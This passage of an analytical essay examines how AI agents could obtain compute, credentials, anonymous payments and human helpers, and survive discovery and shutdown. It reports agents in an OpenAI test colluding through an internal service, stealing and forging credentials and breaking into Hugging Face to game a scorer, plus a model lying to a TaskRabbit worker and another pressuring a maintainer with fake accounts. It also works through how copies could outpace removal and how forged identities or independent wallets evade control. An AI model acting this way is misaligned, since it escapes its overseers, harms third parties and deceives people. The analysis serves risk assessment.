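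A model this small would probably have failed by itself. Guan and colleagues wrote software around it that supplied the technical knowledge it lacked, so good engineering can make up for part of what an agent loses by using a weaker model. An agent would have to write such software itself or get it from somebody. The researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and the experiment can't show how long it would last against people trying to remove it.

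The worm matters for the self-funding condition because it ran entirely on stolen compute and never had to earn anything. Qu and colleagues put self-funding at level 2 and copying at level 3, but an agent that steals its compute can skip earning money, since its costs could stay close to zero for as long as the machines' owners didn't notice.

In both experiments, people told the model to spread, so the results show what models can do when asked, but not whether an agent would try to spread for its own reasons.

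### How large hidden agents could grow

In 2024, METR examined what would happen if AI agents acquired resources, copied themselves and evaded shutdown, which it called rogue replication. It found no decisive barrier to agents doing this on a large scale. Models at the time could not carry out all the steps, so the finding was about what the outside world would do to stop more capable models.

Developers have since given replication less weight in their safety rules, even as models have become better at it. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a model's release.

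The argument that an agent could grow to a large scale depends on reinvestment. An agent that started with eight H100s and put a monthly surplus of 20% into renting more would have 1,000 in a little over two years. No step would be much harder than the one before, and if some copies of the agent were shut down, the others could replace them.

But the surplus is unlikely to stay at 20%. A thousand H100s cost about $2.1 million a month, which is the income from some 3,500 accepted freelance projects. Work on that scale would attract attention and push down the price of such work. Most kinds of fraud would also attract attention, and would bring in less as banks and victims learned to recognise them. More accounts and payments also give investigators more to find. The leading developers' datacenters hold hundreds of thousands of chips, many of them newer than the H100. These companies can sign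 long contracts and raise money from investors, which is hard for an agent in hiding, and they can use the best models to search for the agent.

Both sides could be right, since hidden agents might face no decisive barrier and still never control a large share of the world's compute. A thousand chips could support a great deal of crime but would not be enough to train models that rival the leading developers', so hidden agents would depend on whatever weights other people released or failed to protect.

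This argument about size does not apply to an agent that stays inside a leading developer, where the large datacenters are. Such an agent is limited by how much compute it can use before someone notices. METR's 2026 finding that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments is about this situation and does not overturn the 2024 one. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, METR's researchers did not think any of the models they examined could hide the evidence of going rogue on a large scale.

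## Credentials, payments and human helpers

An agent with enough compute can still only produce text. To send money, copy a file or rent another server, it has to get a system that somebody else built to accept its command. Most systems check whether a credential is valid and what it permits, but they rarely check what its holder is trying to achieve.

Banks treat company managers in much the same way. A controller can sell her firm's plant to herself because her position authorizes her to sign for the firm. Deutsche Bank sent 1MDB's money to Switzerland on the fund's own instructions.

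### Where an agent gets its credentials

The easiest credentials to use are those the employer has granted. A company that wants an agent to repair its software has to let it change the code, and one that wants an agent to book travel has to let it pay. Such an agent can go well beyond what the company wants without breaking into anything, just as a manager can use her signing authority to commit the company to a ruinous contract.

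An agent can also find or steal other people's credentials. Programmers often publish access keys by accident, in shared code or data, and anyone who copies a key can act as its owner until the owner cancels it. The system's records show the owner's name, which may send investigators to the wrong person. But the owner may notice the activity and cancel the key.

Finally, an agent can open an account under an invented name or a real person's name, with that person's consent or without their knowledge. Nobody else uses the account, so the agent is unlikely to be locked out by accident. The difficulty is getting past the supplier's identity check, if it has one.

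An insider's authority to sign contracts is personal. She can't pass it to a large group of accomplices, and her name on a contract helps victims sue her. A digital credential usually works for whoever holds it, so one AI agent can pass it to many others in seconds. The company can cancel the credential just as fast, but only if someone knows that an unauthorized user has it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

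In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing used all these kinds of credentials except new accounts at outside companies. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can break into software. An agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

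Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through an internal service for downloading software packages. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The investigators, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, spent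 six days at OpenAI.

The table shows the main credentials that agents obtained or tried to obtain, starting with events in May. It draws mostly on OpenAI's technical report.

| Source of the credential | What the agents had | What it gave them |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | A shared login for OpenAI's package service | A place to leave one another messages, from May |
| Found | 14 users' Hugging Face credentials, in a public dataset | The power to upload files to Hugging Face as those users |
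| Found | A stranger's account at a storage company | Somewhere to keep files and more credentials |
| Stolen | Hugging Face's own internal credentials | Servers, cloud systems, private code and the staff messaging platform |
| Self-made | Forged administrator credentials for OpenAI's package service | Control of that service |
| Newly opened | Attempts to register with Hugging Face | No new account that OpenAI has observed |

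At the height of the attack, agents could run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and had full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

Most of the agents coordinating the attack stopped running early on 12 July, and the investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Some of them then found that their stolen keys no longer worked, and one posted a warning for the others.

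The agents also had trouble verifying each other's identities. Anyone could post on the message board under any name, and on 13 July one agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began adding cryptographic signatures to important messages. Wijk and colleagues counted 429 signed messages and at least 19 agents that had published a key for checking their signatures.

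A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent had any right to give orders. In one exchange OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. An employee who received such an order could check whether the sender was entitled to give it, but no agent on the message board had been given authority over any other.

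### What the agents wanted

Most of the agents had already worked out the required flag from code on the internet. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they got the flag. They hoped to find data on Hugging Face that would show them how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so they could have passed by just submitting the flag.

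Wijk and colleagues looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Sixty-six were interested in infrastructure or credentials that the group could share, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. These counts overlap because an agent could have several motives.

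None of these motives involved getting money, copying the model weights or finding somewhere else to run them. The agents took over computers, including a machine that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal, but they used them to reach the internet, launch attacks and move data, not to run their own models. Some agents even agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results might help the other agents.

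These agents were still control-seeking, even though they were only pursuing a test score. What they took also fits Tarsney's point that the usefulness of a resource depends on the goal. Credentials could help them get closer to the scorer. Money would have been of little use because OpenAI was already paying for the compute, and storing their weights elsewhere would not have helped on a test that OpenAI would score within days. Their lack of interest in either is therefore weak evidence about what an agent with a longer task would seek.

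The reported motives call for caution. The records were too long for people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, sort them, and did not check the sorting in detail. The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and had switched off many of the safeguards it uses for customers. In later tests, OpenAI found that the ordinary ChatGPT set-up could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

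Fortune (2026) distinguishes the incident from one in which a model copies itself to another machine and multiplies. OpenAI could still identify the model responsible and control its access.

### Inside OpenAI's research computers

The attack on Hugging Face had ended by 14 July, but the agents' access inside OpenAI was still growing. They had first become administrators of the package service on 26 June. OpenAI noticed after the service broke down on 4 July, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. On 13 July, agents obtained the secret key that the service uses to sign administrator credentials.

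A signing key is much more useful to a thief than a password, which stops working once it is cancelled. Whoever has the key can produce new credentials that the system accepts as genuine until the owner replaces it. On 19 July, agents in a separate test, running on a different internal model, found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind, so they didn't have to repeat the theft. They used the material to make a new administrator credential, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports.

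That day agents also became administrators of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. They gained access to credentials for the systems that store the company's secrets and decide who may use its cloud. An alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to investigate. Its staff began stopping the tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products.

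The attempts to register at Hugging Face failed, but those 22 accounts did not need an outside company to accept a new customer. An administrator can create accounts directly, much as a controller who has taken over the board can appoint a finance director who will sign whatever the controller needs.

### Passing an identity check

An agent that leaves its employer's systems has to deal with suppliers that don't know it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studies whether agents could do this. Its RepliBench, published in April 2025, has 20 evaluations of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, including renting a server, obtaining model weights and passing financial companies' identity checks.

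The original RepliBench paper found that models could already rent cloud servers and copy weights past simple security, but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running. AISI's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models on 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025.

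The newer models did best at obtaining compute and money, and worst at installing themselves on a new machine and staying there. The experiments by Air and colleagues suggest that installation has since become less of an obstacle, at least on easy targets. All the RepliBench tasks are simplified, so passing an imitation of a bank's identity check doesn't show that a model could pass a real one. The 60% figure covers several different skills and is not a pass rate for identity checks.

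In a typical online identity check, the customer photographs a passport and then films their face. Software compares the two, and the company may also look up the name in lists of criminals and people under sanctions. An agent has no passport or face, but it can forge both, use those of a real person, or look for a supplier that doesn't check identity.

Even a poor forgery might be enough for an agent that keeps trying. If the forgery passed one check in 20, an agent that applied to 45 suppliers would have about a 90% chance of opening at least one account (1 − 0.95⁴⁵). This calculation is valid only if the suppliers' checks are independent, and many suppliers use the same few verification companies, which may recognise a face or document they have already rejected.

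Many online services ask for much less than a bank does. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI described the episode that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. DataCentreNews UK reports that AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there and notify the affected users.

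The Hugging Face attack exposed a more basic weakness in identity checks, which is that they usually take place when a customer opens an account. Hugging Face rejected some of the agents' attempts to register because they looked automated, but the agents already had the credentials of 14 existing accounts with permission to upload files. One agent chose the stolen credentials for the account that seemed best established, since a dataset's owner would be more likely to grant it access. A stricter check on new customers would have made those 14 accounts more valuable to the agents. To stop agents from using stolen accounts, a company has to notice when the activity on an account no longer looks like its owner's.

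### Money without a name

To pay its own bills, an AI agent needs somewhere to keep money. Xu (2026) points out in *The Agent Economy* that banks ask for government documents and card networks ask for a registered business, and an agent has neither. Xu proposes that agents instead pay and receive money over blockchains, which are transaction records that many computers maintain together.

To hold cryptocurrency, an agent needs only a pair of keys, which ordinary software can generate in a fraction of a second. The private key is a very large random number. The software uses it to calculate a public key, then uses the public key to calculate an address where others can send money. To spend the money, the agent signs an instruction with the private key. The computers that maintain the blockchain verify the signature with the public key, without requiring a name.

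In 2024, a chatbot called Terminal of Truths received a wallet containing a joke cryptocurrency, $GOAT. It promoted the currency online until its holding was worth more than $1 million, according to *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025).

The key is also the money's only protection. Anyone who can read the agent's files can copy the key and empty the wallet, and no bank will reverse the payment. The owner of a rented server could therefore steal the money of an agent running on it, unless the agent runs in a sealed part of the processor that the owner can't read. Some developers already run agents this way. The owner can still switch the server off, and if no other copy of the key exists, nobody can ever move the money.

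Marino and Juels argue that governments can exert control mainly where cryptocurrency meets the rest of the economy. An agent that wants to turn bitcoin into dollars normally needs an exchange, and regulated exchanges have to identify their customers. The agent can try an exchange in a country with weak rules, or avoid dollars altogether by finding suppliers that accept cryptocurrency. Some online markets already rent out chips for cryptocurrency, though they offer far fewer than the large cloud companies.

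Bitcoin is also a risky way to hold money for upcoming costs. If its price falls by a third, an agent with three months' costs in reserve has only enough left for two. The agent could avoid this risk by holding a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency whose issuer promises to exchange each unit for a dollar.

But the companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze them. Marino and Juels write that accounts on a blockchain can never be frozen, which is true of bitcoin but not of these stablecoins. Tether and Circle, the two largest issuers, have built a list of blocked addresses into the programs that run their coins. Once the issuer adds an address to the list, the coins there can't move, even though the holder still has the private key. In November 2023, Tether froze about $225 million that investigators had linked to a fraud ring in Southeast Asia, held in wallets whose owners had their own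 keys.

An issuer can block an address without knowing who owns it, so the agent's lack of a name doesn't protect it. But the issuer has to identify the right address and block it before the agent exchanges its coins for something else. Every transfer is public, which helps investigators, but an agent can create new addresses for free and spread its money among them. A freezing order against an insider has a similar weakness.

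Businesses are building ways for agents to pay with their principals' approval. Some, including services from Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Stripe and Google, let an agent shop for a customer using the existing card networks. The customer, whom a bank has already identified, registers a card and sets limits on what the agent can do with it. The agent gets a substitute card number that works only within those limits and that the bank can cancel. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, adds a signed statement of what the customer has authorised, such as a pair of shoes for up to $120, which the shop can later use as proof.

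A second group uses stablecoins. Under x402, a system that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, a website answers an agent's request by quoting a price. The agent's software sends back a signed payment, and the website delivers the data or service. The agent doesn't need an account with the seller. Honest users like the system because small payments cost little. Xu notes that card processors often charge about 30 cents plus a percentage. On a payment of a tenth of a cent, that fee would be about 300 times the payment.

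The card systems would help a control-seeking agent mainly to spend its employer's money. Each purchase appears on a statement, and the card's limit caps the loss if someone reads the statement and cancels the card. The stablecoin systems suit an agent without a sponsor much better, because a seller that accepts stablecoins may never learn whether a person is behind the payment.

### Hiring people

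An agent with money can hire someone for tasks that require a person, such as filming a face for an identity check, collecting a parcel or plugging in a server.

A worker may help an AI without learning that it is one, as an early test showed. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, evaluators from the group that became METR had the model ask a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher had suggested the site and operated it for the model, so the test shows that GPT-4 could produce a convincing lie but not that it could have done the whole job alone.

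The agents that attacked Hugging Face declined a chance to enlist a person. One had gained access to an email account and proposed writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It consulted the others because it was concerned about manipulating a real researcher, and another agent vetoed the idea. They obeyed the veto but kept breaking into Hugging Face's servers, so they seem to have been more reluctant to deceive people than to break into computers, at least in this instance.

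Serious crimes usually require intent or knowledge, so a courier who honestly believes that a parcel contains books is not guilty of smuggling what is really in it. Courts in England and the United States call such a person an innocent agent, and treat whoever sent the courier as having committed the crime directly. A courier who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids finding out may still be guilty.

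In 2017, two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, by smearing a nerve agent on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport. Both said in their defence that they thought they were taking part in a prank for a video. In 2019, Malaysian prosecutors dropped the murder charge against one and let the other plead guilty to a lesser offence. The North Koreans suspected of organising the attack had left the country within hours.

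In that case there were at least suspects to look for. If an AI agent hires the worker on its own initiative, there may be nobody with a guilty mind, because the worker doesn't know about the crime and criminal law doesn't treat software as a person who can commit one. Prosecutors could charge the developer or whoever started the agent, but would generally have to prove that they intended the crime or at least recklessly ignored the risk. An agent could also divide a job so finely that no worker sees enough to become suspicious. For example, one person could receive a parcel, another could forward it, and a third could rent the office where it ends up.

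Criminals already recruit people this way to move money. A money mule receives a payment in their own bank account and passes it on for a fee, sometimes believing that this is an ordinary job. In an international operation in 2022, police working with Europol identified 8,755 mules but only 222 recruiters. If the recruiter were an AI agent, arresting the mules would slow it down only until it found more.

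Mules can also steal from the agent. Suppose a mule keeps 5% of each transfer and handles $1,000 a week. She earns $50 by passing the money on and $1,000 by keeping it, so honesty pays only if she expects at least 19 more weeks of work. The agent can't sue her. Sending smaller sums limits each loss but doesn't change the number of weeks needed, because her fee shrinks in proportion. An insider has the same problem with a nominee, but may be able to choose a cousin, who would have to face the family after stealing.

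For some jobs, an agent could use a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds a payment and releases it when set conditions are met. This works well if a computer can verify the result, as with a calculation. A computer can't verify by itself that someone has installed a server in an office, so the agent would need to trust a photograph or pay a second person to look.

The bankers and lawyers who help an insider know, or are supposed to know, who their client is, and they sell judgement as well as labour. A good lawyer can warn her that a structure won't survive in court. The law requires bankers, and in many countries lawyers, to ask where a client's money came from, and they risk their licences if they ignore the answer. Someone paid $30 to collect a parcel has no such duty and little to lose. The agent can therefore find willing workers more easily than the insider can find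 a willing banker, but it gets much less help from each worker. It also still needs somebody's bank account if its suppliers won't take cryptocurrency.

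## Surviving discovery and shutdown

PrivatBank sued its former owners in 2017, won in 2025 and still has to find the assets to pay the judgment. While the case ran, the two men could hire lawyers and dispute the court's jurisdiction. Even a guilty insider has the right to hear and answer the case against her. An AI agent has no such right, so an engineer who finds it doing something it shouldn't can stop its process, revoke its keys and switch off its machine within minutes, without a court order.

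Persistence is an agent's ability to keep running, or to restart, after someone tries to stop it. It is the agent's counterpart to escaping arrest. The police have only one insider to find, but an agent may have copies that keep running after one is stopped. So although shutting down an agent is much quicker than jailing an insider, it may be much less effective.

People can't try to stop an agent until they notice it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face operated unchecked on the internet for four days, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026).

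### Inside the developer

METR's Frontier Risk Report is the fullest public study of whether agents could persist inside the companies that build them. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. The four companies let METR read the unedited reasoning of their internal models, and told it how employees used AI and how fast the technology was improving.

METR found that AI agents inside a company could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, one that nobody knew of or had permitted, but not a highly robust one. As 80,000 Hours describes it, an agent could take about as much compute as the employee it worked for could use, set up machines to run more agents, and hide this from casual oversight. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents couldn't hide a sizeable deployment from an active investigation by the company, or keep one going if the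 company made shutting it down a high priority.

An agent can start a deployment in a few successful steps, but to survive an investigation it must complete a long series of steps without a serious mistake. It has to keep its credentials valid, set up backups and communicate with them without leaving suspicious traces. If somebody investigates, the cloud logs, billing records and command histories all have to be consistent with the same innocent explanation. Suppose this takes 100 steps and one error exposes the agent. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has a 13% chance of completing them all. At 99% its chance is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. Real errors are neither independent nor always fatal, but the calculation shows how a modest gain in reliability could make agents much harder to remove.

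The agents were also worst at this sort of work. METR found them strong at tasks where they could try something, see at once whether it had worked, and try again. An agent hiding from investigators gets little feedback and may not get another try after a failure. In one test, the best internal Anthropic models did little better than chance at telling 16 effective plans for evading the company's oversight from 16 ineffective ones. David Rein, the tester who worked inside Anthropic, estimated that staff would catch a model working against the company within days, or weeks at most, and could then reverse most of what it had done.

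The evidence about motive also concerns small deployments. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. An agent that takes extra processors to finish its current task has little reason to prepare for a later investigation.

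The four companies could not veto the report's conclusions, but they could redact material or withdraw silently, and METR used its own judgement about which redactions to disclose. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor important to its assessment, partly because its work depends on good relations with these companies. The finding applies only to these four developers in early 2026, and other companies may have had weaker security.

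METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an exercise from August to October, but that exercise appears to have examined how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, not whether agents could survive a shutdown. In the related *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

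The forecast still looks reasonable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports rapid progress in public models and growing difficulty in measuring it. Air and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that rate, task length would have grown almost fivefold in the nine months after METR's study. But many of these tasks provide clear feedback, so skill at hiding may have grown more slowly.

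Ajeya Cotra helped lead the METR study and later investigated the Hugging Face attack. In August 2026 she wrote that within six months, frontier agents would probably be able to maintain a covert, persistent rogue deployment, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the public evidence didn't rule out that agents had already set one up inside OpenAI in July, since they had built "a self-respawning fleet" on Hugging Face's machines, though he doubted that they had.

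### When copies appear faster than they disappear

A company that owns the datacenter can switch everything off as a last resort, but nobody can do that to an agent whose copies run on machines belonging to many different people. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cited only certain laboratory demonstrations of persistence and described a large gap between these and robust persistence. In experiments since then, agents have copied themselves from server to server, but nobody was trying to remove the copies.

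Qu and colleagues state the condition for surviving removal as a race between two rates:

*λ*(spawn) > *λ*(takedown)

A population of AI agent copies grows on average if new working copies appear faster than owners, suppliers and investigators remove them. No single copy has to last long, because the agent survives through later copies. A population that rents its machines must also fund itself, or it will run out of money to start new copies.

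Growth on average doesn't guarantee survival, because an unlucky population can die out before it becomes large. Suppose each copy starts three new copies a day on average, and defenders remove each copy at an average rate of two a day. Three fifths of the time, the next thing to happen to a copy is that it starts another, and two fifths of the time somebody removes it first. Let *q* be the probability that a single copy's line eventually dies out. If removal comes first, the line ends. If a start comes first, there are two copies, and both of their lines must die out, which has probability *q*². So

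*q* = 2/5 + (3/5)*q*²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 2/3. The smaller one is correct when starts outpace removals, so a line that begins with one copy dies out with probability 2/3, the removal rate divided by the start rate. If there are ten independent copies at the start, the probability that all ten lines die out is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%.

Most failures come early. At these rates, a line started by a single copy has a 56% chance of dying out by the end of the first day. Yet the average population after a week is about 1,100 copies, because the few lines that survive grow so large. Defenders may have to find only one or two machines on the first day, but thousands after a week.

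The table shows how much the outcome depends on the removal rate when each copy still starts three new ones a day.

| Removals per copy per day | Chance that one copy's line dies out | Ten copies | A hundred copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 2% | almost 0 |
| 2.7 | 90% | 35% | almost 0 |
| 2.9 | 97% | 71% | 3% |
| 3 or more | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Against a hundred copies, defenders gain very little by raising the removal rate from 2 to 2.7 a day, since some line will almost certainly survive. If they can raise it above 3, they will eventually remove every copy, however large the population is. At a rate of 4 a day, there is a slightly better than even chance that even a thousand copies will be gone within six days. Slowing the creation of new copies works equally well, because only the ratio of the two rates affects the chance of extinction.

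Nobody has measured these rates for agents on the open internet, but the worm built by Guan and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often copies start new ones. It spread from one machine to about 20 in a week, or roughly 0.4 starts per copy per day. Defenders could have made it shrink by removing each copy after an average of two days. The worm had only 33 machines to attack and must have slowed as the easy ones ran out, so defenders would probably need to be faster than that. On the other hand, those machines had known weaknesses and no defenders, which made spreading easier.

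In practice, neither rate stays constant. Defenders who work out how one copy got in can close the same gap everywhere, and an agent that can revise its methods will look for another. The model also counts only running copies, but someone who has kept the agent's weights and memory on a disk can restart the process after the last running copy is gone.

### What the copies share

The 2% figure assumes that the ten copies are independent of one another. But the simplest way to copy an agent is to copy everything it has, including its passwords, wallet and cloud account. All ten copies may then stop at once if the cloud supplier closes that account.

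Suppose all ten copies need the same key, and there is a 30% chance that somebody cancels it before they can replace it. The chance that the ten copies die out rises from 1.7% to 31% (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.017). Adding copies no longer helps much, because even a thousand copies that share the key have a 30% chance of stopping together. Splitting the ten copies into two groups of five with separate keys lowers the chance that they all die out to 15%, if the two cancellations are independent, because each group has about a 39% chance of dying out.

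Even a small risk adds up if the copies never replace the resources they share. If a supplier has a 5% chance each week of noticing and closing their common account, the copies have only a 7% chance of keeping it for a year, however many copies there are.

Qu and colleagues describe how a developer who starts a population of agents may have them all pay into one wallet and draw their expenses from it. The developer can then stop them from running or multiplying by withdrawing the money. Giving each copy its own wallet removes that control. But developers can profit from shared wallets, so these may appear first, as Qu and colleagues expect. If they do, the first self-supporting populations will be easier to stop than later ones, at least for the developers who released them. Investigators might also be able to stop these populations if they can find the developer or get the wallet's coins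 frozen.

With separate wallets, though, a copy that has a bad month can't draw on another copy's savings, so more copies will go broke. Similarly, copies that never contact one another can't lead investigators to the rest, but they also can't share a stolen password or warn one another that it has stopped working. The agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated through a service that OpenAI owned, which let them pool their discoveries but left their messages where OpenAI could find them.

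Guan and colleagues attribute their worm's resilience to the lack of a single point of failure. Individual copies often failed in their attacks, but others kept returning to difficult machines until an attack worked. Even so, the copies were not fully independent, because only some machines had a chip that could run the model. If defenders had disconnected all of those machines, the copies on the rest would have had no model to use.

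Copies of the same model also behave alike. If they all respond to a particular message in the same unusual way, investigators who discover this can use it to identify every copy they can reach. An agent could avoid this by running different models, but it would then have to rely on them to share its goal.

### Agents without owners

An agent can keep running without resisting anyone if its owner loses track of it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "shadow population" of agents that a company believes it has retired but that are still running. They use resources and take actions that can be traced to the company, although nobody there supervises them. If they can copy themselves across systems that belong to many organisations, no one has the authority to shut them all down.

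Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, consider agents whose owner has died, has lost the key that controls the agent, or is an online organisation whose members have drifted away. If the agent has its own blockchain wallet and earns enough to pay its bills, nothing in the system shows that the owner is absent. Hu and Fangting argue that such an agent cannot die and can only go bankrupt. It freezes when its wallet can't pay for the next transaction, and anyone can revive it by adding funds, even decades later.

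One real example is Spore.fun, launched in 2024. Its agents hold their own wallets and social media accounts, issue cryptocurrencies to raise money, and create successor agents. Sealed parts of processors protect the agents' keys. Observers recorded that some agents survived market pressure while others went extinct, and that descendants came to behave differently from one another. The extinctions show that agents on a system designed to keep running can still fail for ordinary commercial reasons.

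The claim that such agents can't die is also too strong. The blockchain preserves the wallet and the program that controls it, but the model has to run on a processor that somebody powers, and its weights and memory have to be stored somewhere. If the only copy of the agent's key was in a sealed processor that the server's owner has thrown away, putting money in the wallet won't bring the agent back.

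Hu and Fangting's claim about the program itself is better supported. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain. No administrator could halt the program. People who wanted to undo the theft had to persuade most of the network's operators to adopt a new version of its history. A minority refused on principle and kept the old version running. Few ownerless agents would do enough damage to justify that much effort.

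An agent without an owner may also change in ways that nobody corrects. Its memory accumulates, its operators replace its models with new ones, and the methods that earn money last. Hu and Fangting compare such agents to feral animals, which keep the abilities people bred into them but no longer have a keeper responsible for the damage they do. How far an agent would drift is uncertain. One with the same weights and instructions and a small memory might behave much as it did when its owner was alive.

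To explore what governments or engineers might do, Hu and Fangting invented a technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. They then looked for ways to defeat it. A thief could fake an owner's death, or kill her, to inherit her agents. An agent could hire people to pass identity checks for it, invent a human heir and in effect inherit itself. Stricter checks would make a convincing false identity more valuable, so neither side gained a lasting advantage. Hu and Fangting wrote both sides' moves with help from language models, so the exercise identifies weaknesses in the idea but can't show how often anyone would exploit them.

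They expect control to shift to the businesses an ownerless agent deals with, which can freeze its coins or refuse to serve it. This would cut off the agent's money or services without anyone having to find the machine it runs on. An ownerless agent isn't control-seeking in the strict sense, because it has no principal to defy, but it poses much the same practical problem for anyone it is harming.

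### When stopping the agent is expensive

An agent may also keep running because its owner decides not to stop it. Suppose an agent processes all of a company's orders, and shutting it down for an investigation would cost $2 million in lost business. The staff notice odd behaviour and think there is a 5% chance that the agent is seeking control. If it is, leaving it on will do $100 million of harm, $30 million of it to the company and the rest to customers and strangers.

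Leaving the agent on creates an expected loss of $5 million, but the company bears only $1.5 million of it, which is less than the cost of stopping the agent. A company that considers only its own accounts will therefore leave the agent running when it should stop it. Other people bear most of the loss, which is also why a controller with 30% of the shares sells the firm's plant too cheaply.

Stopping the agent tends to become more expensive over time, even if nobody intends it. Each time the company gives the agent another task, the employees who used to do that task move on or forget how. A company that keeps enough trained staff to process orders by hand for a few days might cut the cost of a shutdown to $1 million, and stopping the agent would then be worthwhile even by the company's own figures. But the training costs money every year, and in most years the company will see no return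 on it.

An agent could deliberately make itself expensive to shut down, for example by writing software that only it understands. Managers do something similar when they steer a firm towards projects that depend on their personal knowledge, which economists call entrenchment. But an employer becomes dependent on a useful agent simply by using it, even if the agent doesn't plan this. A patron who blocks an investigation into an insider expects payment, but a company may postpone an investigation of its own agent without being bribed, to avoid losing a week's orders.

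The problem is worse if the suspicion falls on a model rather than on one agent. The company would then have to stop every agent that runs on that model, and its suppliers and customers might have to do the same. If the company had already tested a different developer's model on the same work, it could switch to that model faster than it could hire and train people.

AI developers would find this particularly hard. METR found that agents were doing significant engineering work at the four companies it studied, so pausing them would slow a company's research and perhaps also the investigation. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to sort the records using a model that had taken part in the attack. Platformer reports that they saw no sign that the model had lied but were not confident they would have noticed.

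Delay does little harm only while the agent stays where it is. If it has begun copying itself to other people's machines at the rates in the earlier example, a company that takes three days to decide will face, on average, 20 times as many copies. Switching off the company's own servers will stop only the copies running there.

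## When an AI agent would still need havens, courts or political protection

An AI agent that can start copies of itself faster than anyone removes them has no obvious use for a Cook Islands trust or a friendly minister. It can replace or do without most of what an insider gets from them. The table lists the substitutes and the circumstances in which they would stop working.

| What an insider needs | What it does for her | What an agent can use instead | When the agent would need the original |
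|---|---|---|---|
| A haven for her money | Keeps it from victims and their courts | A cryptocurrency wallet, or spending everything at once | It owns things that a court can find and seize |
| A shell company with nominees | Holds property under another name | Stolen or invented identities | Its suppliers will deal only with a legal entity |
| Courts that let the taking stand | Make her possession permanent | Keys and passwords, which work whoever has a right to them | It needs a court to enforce its own contracts |
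| Protection from prosecution | Keeps her out of prison | Nothing, because nobody can imprison it | It relies on people who can go to prison |
| A state or patron that refuses to give her up | Keeps the police away from her | Copies on machines in several countries | It can't hide its machines, so somebody has to refuse to switch them off |

An AI agent would start to need havens, courts or political protection, as insiders do, if it owned lasting property, worked with human partners or depended on someone refusing to shut it down.

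### Companies that software controls

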